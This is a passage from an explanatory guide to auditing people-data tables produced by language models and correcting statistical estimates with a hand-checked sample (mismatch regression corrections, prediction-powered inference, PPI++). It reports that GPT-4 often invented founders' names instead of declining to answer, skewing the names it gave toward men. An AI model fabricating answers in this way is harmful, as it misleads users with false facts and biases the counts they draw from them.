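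There is direct evidence that errors about people differ by gender, but it is dated because it covers only GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In *Evaluating LLMs for gender disparities in notable persons*, Rhue, Goethals and Sundararajan (2024) asked both models who had founded particular start-ups and who had won Oscars and Nobel Prizes. The table shows how often each model failed to give the right name at its least random setting.

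| Right name missing | GPT-3.5: women | GPT-3.5: men | GPT-4: women | GPT-4: men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up founders | 94% | 95% | 61% | 66% |
| Oscar winners | 38% | 29% | 3% | 2% |
| Nobel laureates | 24% | 35% | 2% | 4% |

The gender gap in accuracy was not consistent across the three lists, so a user can't use the gap measured on one list to correct the totals for another. GPT-3.5 did worse on women among Oscar winners and worse on men among Nobel laureates. Fame may explain much of this difference. The female laureates had on average 260% more search results than the male ones, while the actresses had 17% fewer than the actors.

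When GPT-4 failed to identify a company's founder, it was more likely to make up a name rather than decline to answer if the founder was a woman. About a third of the names it gave for companies with a female founder were male, while 5% of those for companies with a male founder were female. Some of these names may belong to real co-founders, but if most are errors, a count of female founders based on these answers would be too low.

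The evidence on country and language is less direct. In Choi's study, the remaining errors were mainly about researchers with common East Asian surnames. Zhu and colleagues found that coding directly from long, multilingual documents made the results worse, but their test can't separate the effect of language from the effect of length. Neither study gives error rates by country that a user could apply to a list.

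The audit therefore has to measure the differences that matter for the user's question, which takes far more checks than measuring an overall figure. With 100 checks in each of two groups and accuracy around 67%, the margin of error on the difference is 13 points. Reducing it to 5 points would take about 680 checks in each group, more than the invented list contains.

### Relationships between columns

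Many users want to know how one column relates to another, such as whether graduates of one university are more likely to join a certain party. If the model has given some people a namesake's facts, it has in effect made false matches. Statisticians have studied since the 1960s how false matches affect a regression.

Neter, Maynes and Ramanathan (1965) analysed the simplest case, and *Regression Analysis of Data Files that Are Computer Matched* (Scheuren and Winkler, 1993) sets out the model. In this model, every record has the same chance of a correct match, and a mismatched record is equally likely to be joined to any other record in the file. A mismatched pair therefore contains no information about the relationship between the variables, so it pulls the estimated slope towards zero. If a share h of the records are mismatched, the estimated slope is about (1 − h) times the true slope,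 and dividing it by (1 − h) corrects it.

Suppose party membership is 20 points more common among graduates of one university than among other people. If 20% of the universities in the table belong to random other people, the measured gap shrinks to about 16 points. Dividing by 0.8 brings it back to 20.

Large mismatch rates can hide a strong relationship. Wang, Ben-David and colleagues give a fictitious example in *Regression with linked datasets subject to linkage error*, where household income in 2008 explains 52% of the variation in 2010 income when records are correctly matched, but only 3% after mismatching. *Data Analysis after Record Linkage* (Slawski and West, 2025) gives the slopes for the same example, 0.76 and 0.19. Under the simple model, a slope that falls to a quarter of its size implies that about three quarters of the records were mismatched, a far higher rate than most tables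 of people should have.

Scheuren and Winkler doubted that the equal-chance assumption would ever hold in practice. It is even less plausible for a language model, which tends to confuse people with namesakes who have had more written about them. Suppose 10% of the people on a list from each of two countries attended an elite university, but 40% of those namesakes did. If the model confuses 5% of people from the first country and 30% from the second, where surnames are less varied, the table will show 11.5% of the first group and 19% of the second as having attended one. These mismatches create a relationship between country and elite education where none exists, and dividing by (1 − h) would enlarge it.

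Deleting every doubtful row can also cause bias. Scheuren and Winkler point out that people on low incomes may be harder to match by name and address, so an income study that keeps only the certain matches could lose many of these people.

*Regression analysis with linked data* (Lahiri and Larsen, 2005) gives a more flexible correction, in which each possible match has its own probability. Suppose a row has a 60% chance of describing the hydrologist Anna Weber, aged 40, and a 40% chance of describing the lawyer, aged 60. A regression on age would use 0.6 × 40 + 0.4 × 60 = 48 for that row, which is the expected age of the person whose outcome the row contains. Doing this for every row removes the shrinkage if mismatches are unrelated to the outcome once age is taken into account.

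The probabilities have to be accurate. *Analysis of Statistical Models with Linked Data* (Lahiri and Law, 2015) tested a linkage rule with weights carried over from earlier data and a nominal error level of 0.5%. In one test file, the rule made 713 links, of which 272 (38%) were false. With weights estimated from the file itself, one link in 226 was false. In simulations on that file, ordinary regression after the poor linkage differed from the error-free slope by 0.308 on average, compared with 0.006 to 0.075 for the corrected method.

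A user with a model's table doesn't have the match probabilities and usually doesn't have the namesakes' ages. Wang and colleagues use the term "secondary analysis" for work done from only the finished file, and describe it as the harder case. *Relaxing the Assumption of Strongly Non-Informative Linkage Error in Secondary Regression Analysis* (2025) addresses this case when mismatches aren't purely random. For a table of people, the most practical source of information is the audit, if the checkers recorded which errors came from namesakes.

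### Combining the checked sample with every answer

A newer approach uses the checked sample to measure the average error in the model's answers, then subtracts that error from the result for the whole table. Unlike the corrections described so far, it doesn't depend on a theory of how errors arise.

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, proposed the method and showed that its confidence intervals are valid without any assumptions about the model. For a share, the calculation is

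estimate = share flagged in the whole list + average of (truth − model's answer) in the checked sample.

Suppose the user checks 200 random people from the invented list. The model flagged 17 of them, and nine of those are lobbyists. It missed one other lobbyist, so the sample contains ten. The corrected estimate is 0.083 + (10 − 17)/200 = 4.8%.

*Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (Song, Kluger and colleagues, 2026) points out that survey statisticians have long used the same calculation under the name "difference estimator". Its margin isn't always smaller than the margin from the checked sample alone. A refinement, *PPI++* (2023), multiplies the model's contribution by a number λ, chosen to make the margin as small as possible. Setting λ = 0 uses only the checked sample, and λ = 1 gives the original method. Here are the approximate margins for this sample, with λ = 0.52 for PPI++.

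| Invented list: method | Estimated share of lobbyists | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Model's answers only | 8.3% | no valid margin |
| Checked sample only | 5.0% | 3.0 points |
| Correction from error rates | 4.8% | 3.3 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | 4.8% | 2.9 points |
| *PPI++* | 4.9% | 2.2 points |

The original method gains almost nothing here because the model raises so many false alarms. The refined version does as well as about 360 hand checks alone, so the model's answers save about 160 checks. The correction from error rates does worst of the four methods that give a valid margin of error. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that in large samples this correction always has a larger variance than prediction-powered inference when both use the same random sample.

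*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) provides formulas for planning how many hand checks to make when the model's answers already exist. According to the paper, treating those answers as if they were hand-checked gives a number that is too low.

The method has three main conditions, according to Song and colleagues. The checked people must be a random sample of the list. The model must not have learned from the checked answers, so a user who improved the prompt by studying 200 cells needs a different 200 for the correction. And the model's answer must be available for everyone. If the model leaves blanks, the user can count every blank as "no", as long as the same rule applies inside and outside the sample, because the correction also covers the errors this causes.

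The random sampling condition is the easiest to break by accident. If checkers give up on the people they can't find, the sample no longer represents the list, even if the original draw was random. Song and colleagues use housing data to show that when the chance of a label being missing depends on its value, every method gives biased results, including one that uses only the checked cases.

Very small samples are a problem too. Song and colleagues cite a result by Mani and colleagues (2025) that, for normally distributed data, *PPI++* beats the checked sample alone only if the correlation between the model's answers and the truth exceeds 1/√(n − 2), where n is the number of checks. This threshold is 0.07 for 200 checks, which almost any useful model will exceed, but 0.24 for 20.

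*Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (Egami, Hinck and colleagues, 2023) introduces design-based supervised learning, a closely related method for regressions. In one simulation, 90% of the labels were correct, but a regression that used them without correction gave 95% confidence intervals that contained the true value only 40% of the time.

Their method replaces each answer with an adjusted one:

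adjusted answer = prediction + (truth − prediction) / π for a checked person, and just the prediction for everyone else.

Here π is the chance that the user would check that person. The prediction can be the model's answer, or a better guess based on that answer and the other columns. If π is 0.2 and the model wrongly flagged someone the user checked, the adjusted answer is 1 + (0 − 1)/0.2 = −4. This value also corrects for similar errors among the four in five people nobody checked, so it isn't meaningful for one person alone. The regression then uses the adjusted answers as its outcome.

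The method requires π to be known and above zero for everyone, but π can differ between people, so the user can put the checks where they are most useful. With the same 200 checks, the user could cover all 83 flagged people and a random 117 of the other 917. This would correct every flagged entry as well as the total, so it is a better plan for anyone who intends to publish names.

The remaining uncertainty is how many lobbyists the model missed. Each one found among the 117 represents 917/117 = 7.8 people, so finding one gives an estimate of 45 + 7.8, or about 53 lobbyists. Finding none gives an estimate of 45, but the miss rate could still be as high as about 2.6%, which would mean 23 or 24 more lobbyists among the people the model didn't flag.
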